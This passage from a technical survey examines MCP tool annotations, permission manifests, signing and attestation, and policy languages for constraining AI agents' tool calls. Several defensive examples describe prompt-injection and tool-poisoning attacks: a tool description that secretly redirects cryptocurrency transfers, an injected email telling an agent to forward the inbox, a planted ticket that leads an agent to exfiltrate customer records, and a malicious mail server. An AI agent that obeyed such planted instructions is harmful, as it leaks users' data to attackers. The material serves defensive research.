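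In practice, a destructive hint from an unknown server is useful because hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. A host that would otherwise call an unannotated tool without asking becomes more careful when the tool carries the hint. Most server developers aren't trying to deceive anyone, and even a careless developer's hint is some evidence. Hungerford and colleagues suggest using hints as one input to a policy engine that compares them with other signals. Hints are more useful when a company runs its own servers behind a login, because it knows who wrote them.

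The post distinguishes a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which software enforces. It argues that if an annotation is valuable only when it is true, the people proposing it want a contract and should look to the authorisation layer, the transport or the system that runs the tool. A company that needs to be certain a tool can't send data out should block the tool's network access, since a true-or-false field can't guarantee that.

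The distinction is sound, but `readOnlyHint` doesn't fit it well. Its main use is to skip a confirmation, and the post acknowledges that this makes sense only if the host trusts the hint. The hint remains useful for servers the company already trusts, but that is a much narrower role than describing any tool to any host.

A company that writes both the host and the servers doesn't have to wait for new standard fields. Tools already have a `_meta` field, in which anyone can define keys under a name they own. The example company could mark its database tool with `"com.example/customer-data": true` and base its policy on that key. Another firm's host would have no rule for the key and would ignore it.

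### Proposals for richer fields

Several proposals would bring the standard annotations closer to rules like the company's. MCP changes through Specification Enhancement Proposals, or SEPs. According to the Model Context Protocol guidelines, a proposal needs a sponsoring group, moves from draft to review and then goes to the core maintainers, who accept or reject it. In March 2026, five SEPs proposed new annotations or closely related features:

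| Proposal | Subject | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1913 | trust and sensitivity of data | draft |
| SEP-1984 | a broad set of annotations for governance and user interfaces | draft |
| SEP-1561 | `unsafeOutputHint` | proposal |
| SEP-1560 | `secretHint` | proposal |
| SEP-1487 | `trustedHint` | proposal |

SEP-1913, by engineers at GitHub and OpenAI, matters most for the company's policy because it would annotate results as well as tools. Sam Morrow's November 2025 summary, in the discussion of *SEP-1862*, lists hints for sensitive data, private data and malicious activity, plus a field for where the data came from. Each search result could have its own labels, and sensitivity markers would persist as the agent kept working. Kapil Sharma of Microsoft (kapil8811 on GitHub) submitted an experimental kit for the proposal in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*.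 It lets a server declare whether data are medical, personal, financial or login credentials, where a tool's inputs and outputs go, and how severe the outcome of a call could be.

With these fields, servers could declare in a standard form that data are personal and that they are going outside, which are the two parts of the managers' rule. None of the four existing hints covers whether data are personal. But the new fields would still be hints, so the company would again have to decide whose declarations to believe. It would also have to decide whether "personal" is close enough to "customer record", since a list of its own staff is personal data too.

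SEP-1862 addresses the problem of one annotation covering every call to a tool. The host would send the server the intended arguments before making a call and get back annotations for that call. `run_query` could then count as read-only for a `SELECT` and as destructive for a `DELETE`. This would remove many needless questions, but it would also let a dishonest server answer differently each time.

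None of this had become part of MCP by early October 2026. The MCP project set up a Tool Annotations Interest Group in April, but the group can only make recommendations, and its charter leaves open whether MCP needs more static annotations. The changelog for the July 2026 version lists no change to the four hints. MCP's index of proposals, with entries up to 5 October, does not show SEP-1862 or any of the five SEPs as accepted or final.

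Hungerford and colleagues report that the annotation vocabulary is small on purpose. For every new annotation, they ask what a client would do differently because of it. They also report that MCP's users disagree about what they need. Developers of autonomous agents find confirmations a nuisance and prefer to confine the agent, while large companies want many more annotations.

### Permission manifests that software enforces

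An Android app's manifest lists the permissions it needs, such as access to the camera or the user's location, and the operating system blocks access to anything else. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), a study of authorisation in MCP servers, contrasts this with MCP, which has no system-wide layer to restrict what a server can reach. Any checks are written by each server's developer, and some developers write none. According to the study, copying Android's approach is hard partly because MCP servers give access to such varied resources that no single permission interface can cover them all.

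*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) built such a layer anyway for the resources of the computer a server runs on. A file called AgentManifest lists the capabilities the server needs, and a container called AgentBox, an isolated environment in which the server runs, denies it everything else.

The researchers chose the capabilities by collecting 16 uses of AI agents from published papers and matching each to the closest Android permissions. They compared the result with the permission model of Apple's macOS, dropped permissions that only phones need, such as access to body sensors, and merged those that overlapped. They then added some that desktop programs require, such as reading environment variables, which often hold passwords and keys. The final list has fewer than twenty capabilities, including reading files, writing files, running commands and making outgoing network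 connections.

A capability such as "read files" is too broad to grant as it stands, so a server starts up in steps:

1. The host reads the server's manifest, which lists general capabilities.
2. The host turns each capability into a specific permission, such as read access to one folder or a connection to one web address, and asks the user to consent.
3. AgentBox starts the server in a container that contains only the permitted folders and variables, with a firewall that blocks all other addresses.
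4. If the host requests a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBox aborts the run.

A server that falsely claims to be read-only in MCP's hints gets less scrutiny, whereas one that leaves file writing out of its AgentManifest can't write files. A dishonest author would have to ask for more than the server needs, and the request would appear in the consent dialog, where the user might notice it.

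Few developers will write these files unprompted, so Bühler and colleagues also had language models generate them from source code. One model drafted five manifests for each of 296 popular servers, and a stronger model merged the drafts. The abstract reports an accuracy of 80.9%, but this is based on few replies. The researchers sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% never answered. The percentages in the paper correspond to 17 acceptances, four rejections and four discussions still open. The 80.9% is the share of acceptances among the 21 settled cases.

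A more informative test compared the generated manifests with ones that two of the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers. The two sets agreed on 787 of 816 entries, or 96.4%, but many of those entries were easy because most servers don't need most capabilities. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Of the 29 mismatches, 23 were capabilities that the generator had left out, which would stop a server from working properly but wouldn't expose anything.

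Bühler and colleagues then ran malicious servers inside AgentBox, using manifests they had written or checked by hand. AgentBox stopped nine attacks. In one, a server tried to steal the private keys used to log in to other computers. In another, a maps server secretly switched to an attacker's address, and the firewall blocked the connection. The added delay was small, at under a millisecond per operation and a few hundred milliseconds when a server started.

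The attacks that AgentBox didn't stop stayed within the servers' permissions. In one, a clock tool's description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers through an attacker's address whenever the model used a separate payment tool. The payment server then made an ordinary call to a service it was permitted to contact. AgentBox also didn't stop an SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into an argument, because the server needed its database connection.

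The invented company would run into the same limit. `send_email` and `post_message` both need an outgoing network connection, as did 83.1% of the 296 servers. AgentBox could restrict the mail server to the company's mail provider, but the customer table and the March sales total would both go out over that connection. Permissions also apply to a whole server, so all its tools share them. A container can confine only programs on machines the company controls, so it can't confine remote servers like those in the census.

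## How can a policy engine know that a manifest is true?

A manifest can be false because its author was careless, because its author lied, or because somebody changed the tool after the company had approved it with an accurate manifest. A careless author might, for instance, add a feature to the code and leave the old description in place. A policy engine can't distinguish these cases, because in each one it receives a well-formed manifest that leaves out an effect. But they call for different remedies. A careless author will usually fix a mistake once someone points it out, while a dishonest author will work around any check that depends on the author's cooperation. A check that the company runs only once, at approval, will miss later changes.

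A tool's description can also contain instructions aimed at the model. This attack is called tool poisoning, and the MCPTox benchmark measures it. It is a separate problem from false descriptions, because a poisoned description may still describe the tool correctly.

### How often descriptions and code disagree

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with source code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers written in Python. (This group, at Fudan University, is not the one whose counts of schemas and annotations appear above.) They write Φ for what a tool does and Ψ for its side effects, and call a tool inconsistent if

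Φ<sub>claim</sub> ≠ Φ<sub>act</sub> or Ψ<sub>act</sub> ⊄ Ψ<sub>claim</sub>,

that is, if the code does something other than the described job, or has a side effect that the description leaves out. Declaring a side effect that never happens doesn't count. They divide inconsistencies into seven categories, which they illustrate with a tool described as "search local files by name". The last column gives the resulting error in *Ê*, the engine's estimate of a call's effects.

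| Category | What the code does | Error in *Ê* |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | also searches cloud storage | missing effect |
| Overclaimed function | searches local files only, though the description promises the cloud too | effect in excess |
| Misclaimed function | deletes the file | both |
| Ambiguous function | searches files, though the description is only "process local files" | either |
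| Heavy use of resources | first indexes the whole disk | missing effect |
| Change of state | opens the folder to every user of the computer | missing effect |
| Data leak | uploads the search text to a remote server | missing effect |

Their checker, DCIChecker, first uses an ordinary program to find each tool in the source and gather the code behind it: the function that handles the call, the project's own helper functions to a depth of three, and any sensitive operations, such as network requests. A language model then compares this code with the tool's description. Because a model's answers tend to follow whatever the question suggests, the researchers prompt it twice, once asking whether the two are consistent and once whether they are inconsistent. If the answers differ, they use a third prompt to compare the reasons given for each.

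The researchers tested the checker on 400 tools that they had checked by hand. The first prompt alone found only 47% of the real mismatches. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. When the third prompt settled disagreements between the first two, the checker found 97% of the mismatches, and 4% of its alarms were false.

In the full sample, 2,170 tools had no description. The checker flagged 1,907 of the other 17,030, or 11.2%. (The abstract's 9.93% is the same count divided by all 19,200 tools.) Sixty percent of the mismatches were on 183 servers, but 35% of servers had at least one. If a company picked ten of these servers at random, the chance that none had a flagged tool would be about 0.65<sup>10</sup>, or 1.3%.

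The true mismatch rate is probably somewhat higher than 11.2%. In the hand check of 400 tools, 8 of the 200 that the checker had flagged were false alarms, and 5 of the 200 it had passed were real mismatches. Passed tools outnumber flagged ones by eight to one in the full sample, so each miss represents about eight times as many tools as each false alarm. Scaled up, these rates give about 1,830 real mismatches among the flagged tools and 380 among the rest, or 13% of all tools with a description. The checker would then have found about 83% of the mismatches instead of 97%. This estimate is rough because it relies on only five misses.

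These mismatches are less of a risk to a policy engine than their total suggests. Undeclared side effects make up 24.8% of them, which is about 2.8% of the tools with a description. Overclaimed functions, the largest category at 35.4%, usually just make an engine too cautious, but they are dangerous when the claimed function is a safeguard. One tool for placing orders on an exchange was described as asking the user for approval first, but its code placed the order straight away. An engine that relied on the description might well skip its own request for approval. Another tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service, so the invented company could expose a customer's contract by converting it.

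The study doesn't measure how often annotations are wrong, because the researchers compared the code only with names, schemas and free-text descriptions. Shi, Zhang and colleagues also avoid attributing motives to individual developers, since an outdated description and a deliberate lie can look the same in the code. A company could run such a checker before approving a server if it can get the source code. How well this would work against a dishonest author is unknown, because neither of the study's test sets consisted of code written to fool the checker.

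### Changes after approval

In September 2025, Koi Security found what it called the first malicious MCP server in use. The server was a package named `postmark-mcp` that let agents send email through the mail service Postmark. An impostor had copied Postmark's code and republished it under the same name on npm, a public software registry. Fifteen versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the impostor.

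This change would have defeated the example company's rule for `send_email`. The engine would allow a message addressed to a colleague, and the server would then add a recipient who never appears in the call's arguments. Comparing the manifest with an approved copy would probably not have revealed the change, because the new line was in the code.

The package also had a shorter track record than fifteen versions might suggest. The impostor uploaded it on 15 September and released the malicious version two days later, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025).

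An approved tool can change in other ways. Shen and colleagues list swapping the description after a security review, redirecting the server's address to an attacker's machine, and compromising a software library that the server depends on. The server's author may not know that the library has been compromised. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds the case of a server that reverts to an older version with known weaknesses, so that a review of the newer version no longer applies.

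If the change shows up in the manifest, a host could catch it by comparing the new manifest with the old one, but *ChainWatch* (2026), a paper on detecting multi-step attacks, points out that Model Context Protocol (MCP) clients have no built-in way to do this. A server can notify clients that its tool list has changed, but a dishonest operator can choose not to send the notification. Most clients don't act on it anyway, according to MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026), a note by a server operator. Since the July 2026 version of MCP, each tool list also comes with a period during which clients may treat their copy as fresh, so even an honest change can take a while to reach the policy engine.

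### Working out effects from the code

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving a tool's effects from its code and ignoring what its author wrote about them. In its example, a tool called `write_file` is described as writing content to a file at a given path. The tool also reports each call and the size of the content to a metrics service, which the description doesn't mention. These reports may not matter for an open-source project, but they could reveal something about confidential code.

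Suppose the user's policy allows file writes only inside a workspace folder and forbids network traffic when the data are sensitive. The design, from researchers at Brown University, then works as follows:

1. The tool's developer runs a static analysis, a program that examines code without running it and considers everything the code could do. It looks for calls to library functions that the researchers have marked as writing files, using the network and so on. No language model takes part, so the same code always gives the same result.
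2. The analysis produces a short summary called a synopsis. For `write_file`, the synopsis lists three effects: the path affects a file write, the content affects a file write, and the content affects a network write.
3. The server sends the synopsis to the client when they connect, and the client's policy engine compares it with the policy. It has to refuse the tool, because nothing in the code keeps the writes inside the workspace.
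4. The developer replaces the plain file write with a small sandbox, a wrapper around that one operation. The wrapper takes a list of permitted folders and fails if the path lies outside them.
5. The developer runs the analysis again. This time it also checks that the file write goes through the sandbox and that no other code can alter the list of folders on the way there.
6. With each call, the client sends the limits for that call. One user's call can be confined to one folder while another user's call, running at the same moment, is confined to a different one.

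In the example, the metrics report still has no sandbox, so the engine still blocks `write_file` when the data are sensitive and allows it otherwise. The synopsis somewhat overstates the report's effect. Only the size of the content leaves the computer, but the synopsis records that the content affects a network write, so an engine that relies only on the synopsis has to assume that the content itself could be sent.

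A synopsis would be much more useful for the company's policy than MCP's four hints because it connects particular arguments to particular effects. An engine could use it to determine that whatever the agent puts in `content` may influence what is sent over the network.

Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on one server written in Rust. They used three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version, and replayed recorded sessions so that every method received the same calls. The full design made the right decision in all six cases. Static analysis alone got five right, blocking legitimate file writes because it couldn't determine where they would go. A fixed sandbox around the whole server got three right, the same as with no protection. The researchers call these results preliminary. They had added the hidden metrics report to the server themselves, and an "oracle" supplied the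 correct policy for each prompt, so the test shows that the parts work together but not how often the design would succeed on other people's tools.

Rust helped, because its strict rules make code easier to analyse. The researchers expect more false refusals with Python and JavaScript. The analysis also stops where a tool hands work to another system, such as a shell, a database or a web service. This seriously limits its use for the example company, because `run_shell` and `run_query` only hand over work, and `send_email` would probably pass the message to a mail provider's web service. The prototype can restrict which internet domains a tool contacts, but it can't distinguish reading from posting on the same domain.

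The client also needs a reason to believe the synopsis, which comes from the same untrusted server as the manifest. The design therefore needs remote attestation, in which special hardware on the server certifies exactly which program is running. The client can then confirm that it is the program the developer analysed. Attestation would also expose later code changes, because the altered program would no longer match. The prototype's three components (the analyser, the sandbox library and the modified client) don't provide attestation. The threat model also covers negligent or confused developers but excludes tampering with the server's machine, operating system or compiled program. The design therefore offers less protection against a dishonest operator, who controls the machine.

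### What a signature proves

A digital signature needs less from the server than attestation does. The author signs a file with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. ETDI, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, applies this to tool definitions. As Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, describe it, the author signs the name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions together. The client verifies the signature, asks the user to approve the tool, and stores the version number with a hash, a short fingerprint of the content that changes if the content does. When the tool comes up again, the client acts on what it finds:

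- If the version is newer, it asks the user to approve the tool again.
- If the version is the same but the hash differs, it reports that the content has changed and asks again.
- If the version is older, it follows a local rule to allow, warn or block, which deals with the rollback described above.

If the author has kept the private key secret, the signature proves who wrote the definition and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the definition is accurate, because the author may have been careless or lied.

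ETDI catches changes to a tool's definition, but it may miss the change of behaviour it was meant to stop in Bhatt and colleagues' own example. In that example, a user approves a tool called "Daily Wallpaper" that downloads pictures and sets them as the desktop background. Weeks later, its provider changes the code so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial keywords and uploads what it finds, but keeps the same version number. If the definition stays the same, the signature and hash remain valid. ETDI can add a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the interface behind it, but the provider can add this search without changing that interface.

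A signature would have helped somewhat against the fake Postmark package, because the impostor couldn't have signed it as Postmark. But the impostor could have signed it under another name, and a user who didn't know to expect Postmark's key might have accepted the signature.

Repeated approval also burdens users. The client can't safely skip approval when only the wording of a tool's description has changed, because, as MCProspero points out, new wording changes how the model uses the tool. A company with many servers would therefore be asked to approve a good number of harmless edits.

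### Admitting a server with a closed list of tools

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system from Metere's company, Enclawed, that signs a statement about the server instead of its tool definitions. The server publishes a document with its identity and the level of sensitive data it may handle. Before using the server, the host checks that the document was signed with a key on the host's list of trusted keys, that the key's owner may vouch for that level, and that the level is high enough for the call. This is weaker attestation than the Brown design needs, because it doesn't verify which program is running. The host also keeps a list of permitted tools for each server and refuses any other tool before contacting the server.

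Enclawed built this to connect its agent to Google's mail server. Its list for that server includes tools for searching mail and drafting messages but not `delete_everything`, so a request for that tool fails even if the server offers it. Google doesn't publish a signed manifest, so the host relies on one that Enclawed signed itself. Most of the protection then comes from the list of tools, which a company can maintain without the server operator's help.

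To test the system, Metere had a language model generate 27,025 variations on tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the host rejected all of them. The large number of rejections adds little evidence, because the host accepts only exact names and valid signatures, and any correctly written code would reject all of these inputs. A smaller set of attacks was more informative because it exposed a weakness in an earlier version, which he then fixed.

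None of the tests checked whether a permitted tool does what its manifest declares. Metere acknowledges that an admitted server can still misbehave within its permitted tools or change a tool after admission, and he leaves such changes to a separate monitor. The list would have blocked a new tool called `forward_all_mail`, but the fake Postmark server forwarded mail from within its ordinary tool for sending mail.

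### Labels written by the operator

The company can also label the tools itself, and the policy engine can use those labels instead of the authors'. ContextForge, IBM's gateway for MCP, allows this. According to IBM's *Tool Annotations*, an administrator registers a server and the gateway discovers its tools. The administrator then looks up each tool's identifier and sets its annotations through a web page or an API.

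The company can then apply one definition to all its tools. IBM describes `destructiveHint` as a warning of irreversible changes, which is broader than MCP's definition. Under IBM's definition, the company could mark `send_email` as destructive even if the tool's author hasn't.

The accuracy of the labels depends on how carefully people assign them. An administrator who copies them from a tool's description also copies any mistakes or deliberate falsehoods in it. Experts can make honest mistakes too. For example, IBM's documentation warns that writing to a database is usually unsafe to repeat, but one of its examples marks a tool called `create-user` as safe to repeat. For doubtful cases, IBM advises marking a tool as destructive, which is also MCP's default.

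Upkeep is the main burden. If a proper review of one tool takes 15 minutes (an assumption, and a low one for tools with much code behind them), the 40 tools in the earlier illustration would take ten hours, and the 91 tools on GitHub's server nearly 23. The company would have to repeat some of this work with every new version. IBM's procedure has no step that withdraws a label when the tool changes, so a label can remain in place after the code it described has changed.

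### The remedies against the three failures

| Remedy | Careless author | Dishonest author | Change after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing description and code with a language model | finds most mismatches | untested on code written to fool it | only if someone repeats the check |
| Static analysis, sandboxes and attestation | works for effects inside the analysed code | the same, unless the operator tampers with the machine | a changed program fails attestation |
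| Signed, versioned definitions | no help | stops impersonation only | catches new definitions but can miss new code |
| Signed admission and a closed list of tools | no help with listed tools | keeps out servers that no trusted party vouches for | blocks new tools but not changes to listed ones |
| Labels written by the operator | works if the operator examines the tool | works if the operator looks beyond the description | no help until someone revises the label |

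Where the server runs largely determines which of these a company can use. A company that runs the server on its own machines can install one fixed version, check its code, label its tools and keep the labels until it upgrades. A company that had kept the Postmark package at version 1.0.15 would not have received the malicious line. But staying on one version also holds back security updates.

The company can't pin the version of a remote server and often can't read its code. Until operators offer attestation, it has to rely on its list of permitted tools, its own labels and whatever it knows about the operator. It can still safely label every tool on another firm's server as sending data out, because any call sends the arguments to that firm, whatever the tool does with them.

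## In what language can one policy cover many tools?

Once the company knows what its tools do, it still has to write the managers' policy (no customer records leave without approval) in a form that a policy engine can run. Researchers and vendors have tried four main kinds of language: conditions on each tool's arguments, conditions on attributes of users and tools, logic programs, and the types of a programming language. All four still need *Ê*, the engine's map from calls to effects, but they put it in different places.

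### Rules for each tool and its arguments

The most direct approach is to list what each tool may do. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use rules of this form:

allow or forbid *tool* when {*conditions*}, fallback *action*.

The conditions test the arguments of that one tool. They can compare numbers, look up a value in a list or match text against a pattern. The fallback is what the engine does when it blocks a call. It can end the run, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent tries something else.

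In a slightly simplified notation, the company's policy might look like this, with "ask the user" as the fallback of every `forbid` rule:

```
forbid send_email    when { not (to match ".*@company.example") }
forbid post_message  when { not (channel_id in [101, 102]) }
forbid create_gist   when { true }
allow  send_email    when { true }
allow  post_message  when { true }
allow  run_query     when { true }
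```

For each call, the engine checks the tool's `forbid` rules, then its `allow` rules, and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If none applies, it refuses the call. `run_shell` has no rule here, so the agent can't use it.

These are the tool-level rules from the earlier table in a new notation, and they have the same gaps, because a condition can refer only to the arguments of its own call. *Ê* is spread across the conditions. Whoever wrote the first line had to decide what "leaving the company" means for email, then decide again for chat channels.

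Progent partly makes up for this by writing a new policy for every task. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and allows only what the task seems to need. For the request to email March's sales total to the accountant, it might allow `run_query` and allow `send_email` only when `to` is `kim@accountants.example`. If a planted support ticket then leads the agent to try to email the customer table to an attacker, the engine blocks the email because no rule allows that address. The engine would still let the agent email the customer table to the accountant, which breaks the managers' policy but doesn't help the attacker.

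### How permissions grow during a task

An agent often learns only partway through a task which tools it needs. In Progent's example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has sent by email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The instructions in the list are to summarise recent emails and post the summary on the chat service Slack. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Both sets of instructions require more permissions than the first policy grants, and both reach the agent as text in a tool's result.

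After such a result, a model proposes an updated policy and a separate program compares it with the current one. Write *A*(*P*) for the set of calls that policy *P* allows. Changing *P* to *P′* is a narrowing if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

and an expansion otherwise. To find out which, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula over numbers, text and so on can be true. The solver looks for a call that *P′* allows and *P* doesn't.

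Suppose *P* allows email only to Kim and Lee, two accountants at the same firm. If *P′* allows only Kim, the solver finds no call that *P′* allows and *P* forbids, so Progent applies the update automatically. If *P′* allows any address at the firm, the solver can find a counterexample, such as an email to a third accountant, and the update has to wait for approval. An update that removes ten permissions and adds one also counts as an expansion. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink, even if an attacker fully controls what the updating model reads. Shi, He and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

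The Progent paper describes tests on two benchmarks of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB), with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, 70.3% succeeded without it and 3.9% with it. The paper reports that the agent still completed about as many of its ordinary tasks on both. An older defence that only chose which tools to make available, ignoring the arguments passed to them, stopped fewer attacks on AgentDojo and reduced task completion more.

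The improvement in these figures came from the policies the model wrote, not from the solver's guarantee, because the researchers set the system to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The first policy for each task, without any updates, already cut AgentDojo's rate to 2.5%. The rate fell to zero when a careful reviewer approved or rejected each change. But the researchers assumed that this reviewer would reject any expansion that added a malicious address, and real reviewers may not recognise one.

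On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates were expansions that needed approval. This is encouraging, but how often users are interrupted also depends on how many updates each task involves. The solver also treats all expansions alike, so a new permission to view a calendar needs approval just as a new permission to send money does, unless the user has exempted the calendar tool in advance.

### Attributes of users, tools and data

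Attribute-based rules test properties, such as a user's role or a tool's category. In Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuard*, a rule can refer to the agent's identity and trust level, the tool's attributes and arguments, the destination address and the earlier calls in the session. It can allow a call, deny it or send it for review. The following rule for the company adapts an example from AgentGuard's *Quick Deployment*, with the last line in plain words:

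```
RULE: customer_records_by_mail
TRACE: Query -> ...? -> Mail
CONDITION: Query.name == "run_query"
           AND Mail.name == "send_email"
           AND Mail.to != "kim@accountants.example"
POLICY: (send to a person for review)
```

The `TRACE` line means that a query came at some point before the email. This lets the rule depend on the history *h*, which Progent's conditions can't do. But the rule checks only the order of the calls, so after a single database query it would hold up even an email telling a supplier "running ten minutes late".

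It also names both tools, so the company needs a rule for every pair. Two of its tools can read customer records (`run_query` and `run_shell`) and four can send data out (all except `run_query`), which makes eight pairs. If an administrator instead marks each tool as "reads customer records" or "sends outside", six labels and one rule cover all eight pairs. Those labels are *Ê* written as attributes. Luo and colleagues report no measurements, so how well such rules work in practice is unknown.

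A related system, AgentSpec, puts the map into program code. *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025) describes its rules, which combine a triggering event, conditions and an action, such as asking the user or making the model re-examine its plan. Luo and colleagues object that users themselves have to write much of the code that detects each condition.

The best-known commercial example uses Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Since March 2026, AWS has offered Cedar policies to all customers of its agent platform, AgentCore. As AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes it, a gateway intercepts each call and checks it against the policies. A policy has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope that specifies the user, action and resource, and conditions that can refer to the tool's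 arguments and the user's login token, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. One of AWS's examples lets a user called `refund-agent` process refunds only below $500. The nearest Cedar rule to the company's policy for email would be roughly:

```
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Mail__send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<company gateway>"
)
unless { context.input.to like "*@company.example" };
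```

This is much the same as the first Progent rule, except that Cedar can only allow or deny, so asking a person has to happen outside Cedar. For example, a manager who approves an email could issue a login token with a tag that the rule accepts.

Cedar policies on AgentCore can also use a classifier. In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, a post from the cloud consultancy Classmethod, the gateway gets scores between 0 and 1 from AWS's content filter, and the policy compares them with thresholds. If a classifier could recognise customer records, a rule could check an email's text as well as its recipient. The rule would still be exact, but its result would be only as reliable as the score.

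In *Policy contract*, the security company Arcjet tells developers to attach a fixed label, such as `email.sent` or `refund.issued`, to each guarded action, and the label selects the policy. A company could give every tool that sends mail the same label and write one policy for all of them. But a developer has to put the label in the application's code, so this approach doesn't suit a tool that an MCP host discovers at run time.

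### Logic programs over capabilities and effects

A logic program can keep the managers' rule and the map completely separate. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses answer set programming, in which a solver works out everything that follows from a set of facts and rules. In the notation below, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and".

```
ask(J) :- reads(I, customer_records), before(I, J),
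          sends_outside(J), not approved(J).

reads(I, customer_records) :- calls(I, run_query),
                              uses_table(I, customers).
sends_outside(J) :- calls(J, create_gist).
sends_outside(J) :- calls(J, send_email), outside_recipient(J).
```

The first rule is the managers' policy *R*, or close to it. It requires the program to ask a person about call J if an earlier call I read customer records, J sends something outside and nobody has approved J, and it doesn't name a tool. The other three rules are part of *Ê*, and the company can add to them without changing the first. The agent can send March's sales total to the accountant without the program asking anyone, as long as the agent hasn't also read the customer table. If it has, the program asks about every later message to an outsider, because it checks the order of calls and can't follow the data. Information-flow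 labels, which travel with the data, are meant to solve this problem.

ToolGuardian's own rules are similar. In its main example, one tool reads database records and another updates a project on GitHub. Each is acceptable alone, but a rule blocks an external update that follows a sensitive read unless the policy makes an exception. The rule refers only to kinds of data and effects, so it would also apply to a different database and project service.

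Ravindran and Deochake collect the facts in four stages, each more demanding than the last. They read the tool's description, record its requests to the operating system, run it against imitation services, and finally analyse its source code. They tested this on eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants of real open-source tools. The variants kept the original descriptions. From descriptions alone, the logic program classified 8 of the 16 correctly, no better than chance. With facts from the first three stages, it classified 14 correctly, rejecting six malicious tools and no harmless ones. Adding facts from the source code led it to reject a seventh malicious tool but also two harmless ones, because legitimate administrative tools have dangerous capabilities too.

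The score of 14 out of 16 is less impressive than it sounds, because the program admitted all eight harmless tools only with restrictions, which the scoring counts as admission. The two malicious tools it failed to reject got either restrictions or a warning. The value of the result therefore depends heavily on whether the restrictions would stop a malicious tool from doing harm.

To test whether logic was the right language, the researchers gave the same facts to a Python program with risk scores and to a language model with written instructions. With three stages of evidence, the logic, the program and the model were equally accurate at rejecting tools. All three also correctly judged 20 scenarios in which an agent used admitted tools, 12 with a single call and eight with several. The scenario result is weak evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, they designed the scenarios and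 the rules together.

The tests with rules removed were more useful. Without its rules about combinations of calls, the Python program wrongly allowed four of the eight scenarios with several calls. Without explicit rules in its instructions, the language model got only 15 of the 20 scenarios right, blocking four harmless ones and allowing one harmful one. These failures show that accurate facts are not enough without explicit rules, but not that a logic program states those rules better than Python does. The argument for logic rests on auditing, since a reviewer can read the rules and the solver can report which ones led to a refusal. Running the solver took negligible time, and most of the effort went into designing the vocabulary, the rules and the exceptions.

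### Types in a programming language

With the fourth approach, the agent writes a small program instead of making calls one at a time, and a type checker examines the program before it runs. A type is the kind of value something is, such as a number or text. In a pure language such as Haskell, types also record effects, such as writing files or using the network. A function that may have these effects has a different type from one that only computes, so the checker rejects a program that uses such a function but is declared to only compute.

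*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses this to enforce policies. Its first example is an agent that compiles bibliographies and may write only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that fetches an entry from DBLP returns it inside a sealed wrapper, and the function that writes to the file accepts only wrapped entries. The agent can sort and filter entries with any code, but it cannot create a wrapped entry itself.

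The company could do the same with customer records. In the following signatures, `::` means "has the type", and each arrow leads from an argument towards the result:

```
customerRows :: Sql -> CompanyIO (Customer Rows)
salesTotal   :: Month -> CompanyIO Int
sendEmail    :: Address -> Text -> CompanyIO ()
sendRecords  :: Address -> Customer Rows -> CompanyIO ()
```

`CompanyIO` marks a program that can have only the effects the company allows. `sendEmail` accepts only ordinary text, so a program that uses it to send `Customer Rows` fails the check and never runs. The only way to send them is `sendRecords`, which the company would write so that it asks a person whenever the address is outside the company. March's total is an ordinary number, so the agent can email it without asking anyone, even if it has also looked up customers.

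This comes closest to the managers' policy, but the signatures are *Ê* in another form, and the type checker doesn't verify that they are correct. Whoever wrote `salesTotal` decided that a monthly total isn't a customer record, but if only one customer bought anything in March, the total is that customer's bill. The sealed wrapper also stops the agent from reading the records itself, so the company would need more functions for tasks such as summarising customers' complaints. `run_shell` is a bigger problem, and the company would have to leave it out or replace it with functions that do specific jobs.

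In return, any property the language ensures for all programs that pass the type checker also holds when agents write parts of the program, as Zhou and colleagues prove. Their proof replaces each request to an agent with an ordinary function that queries the model, then checks and runs the program it returns. The result is a normal program in the language, so the language's existing guarantees cover it. An agent can start other agents but can't give them more permissions than it has.

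In a test with 100 bibliography tasks, an ordinary agent with a web search tool got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations. The typed version made no such errors in 925 citations. A second test used the Slack tasks from AgentDojo, with an existing Haskell library that tracks where data came from. Four recent models completed 14 to 18 of the 21 tasks without a policy, and 8 to 10 with one.

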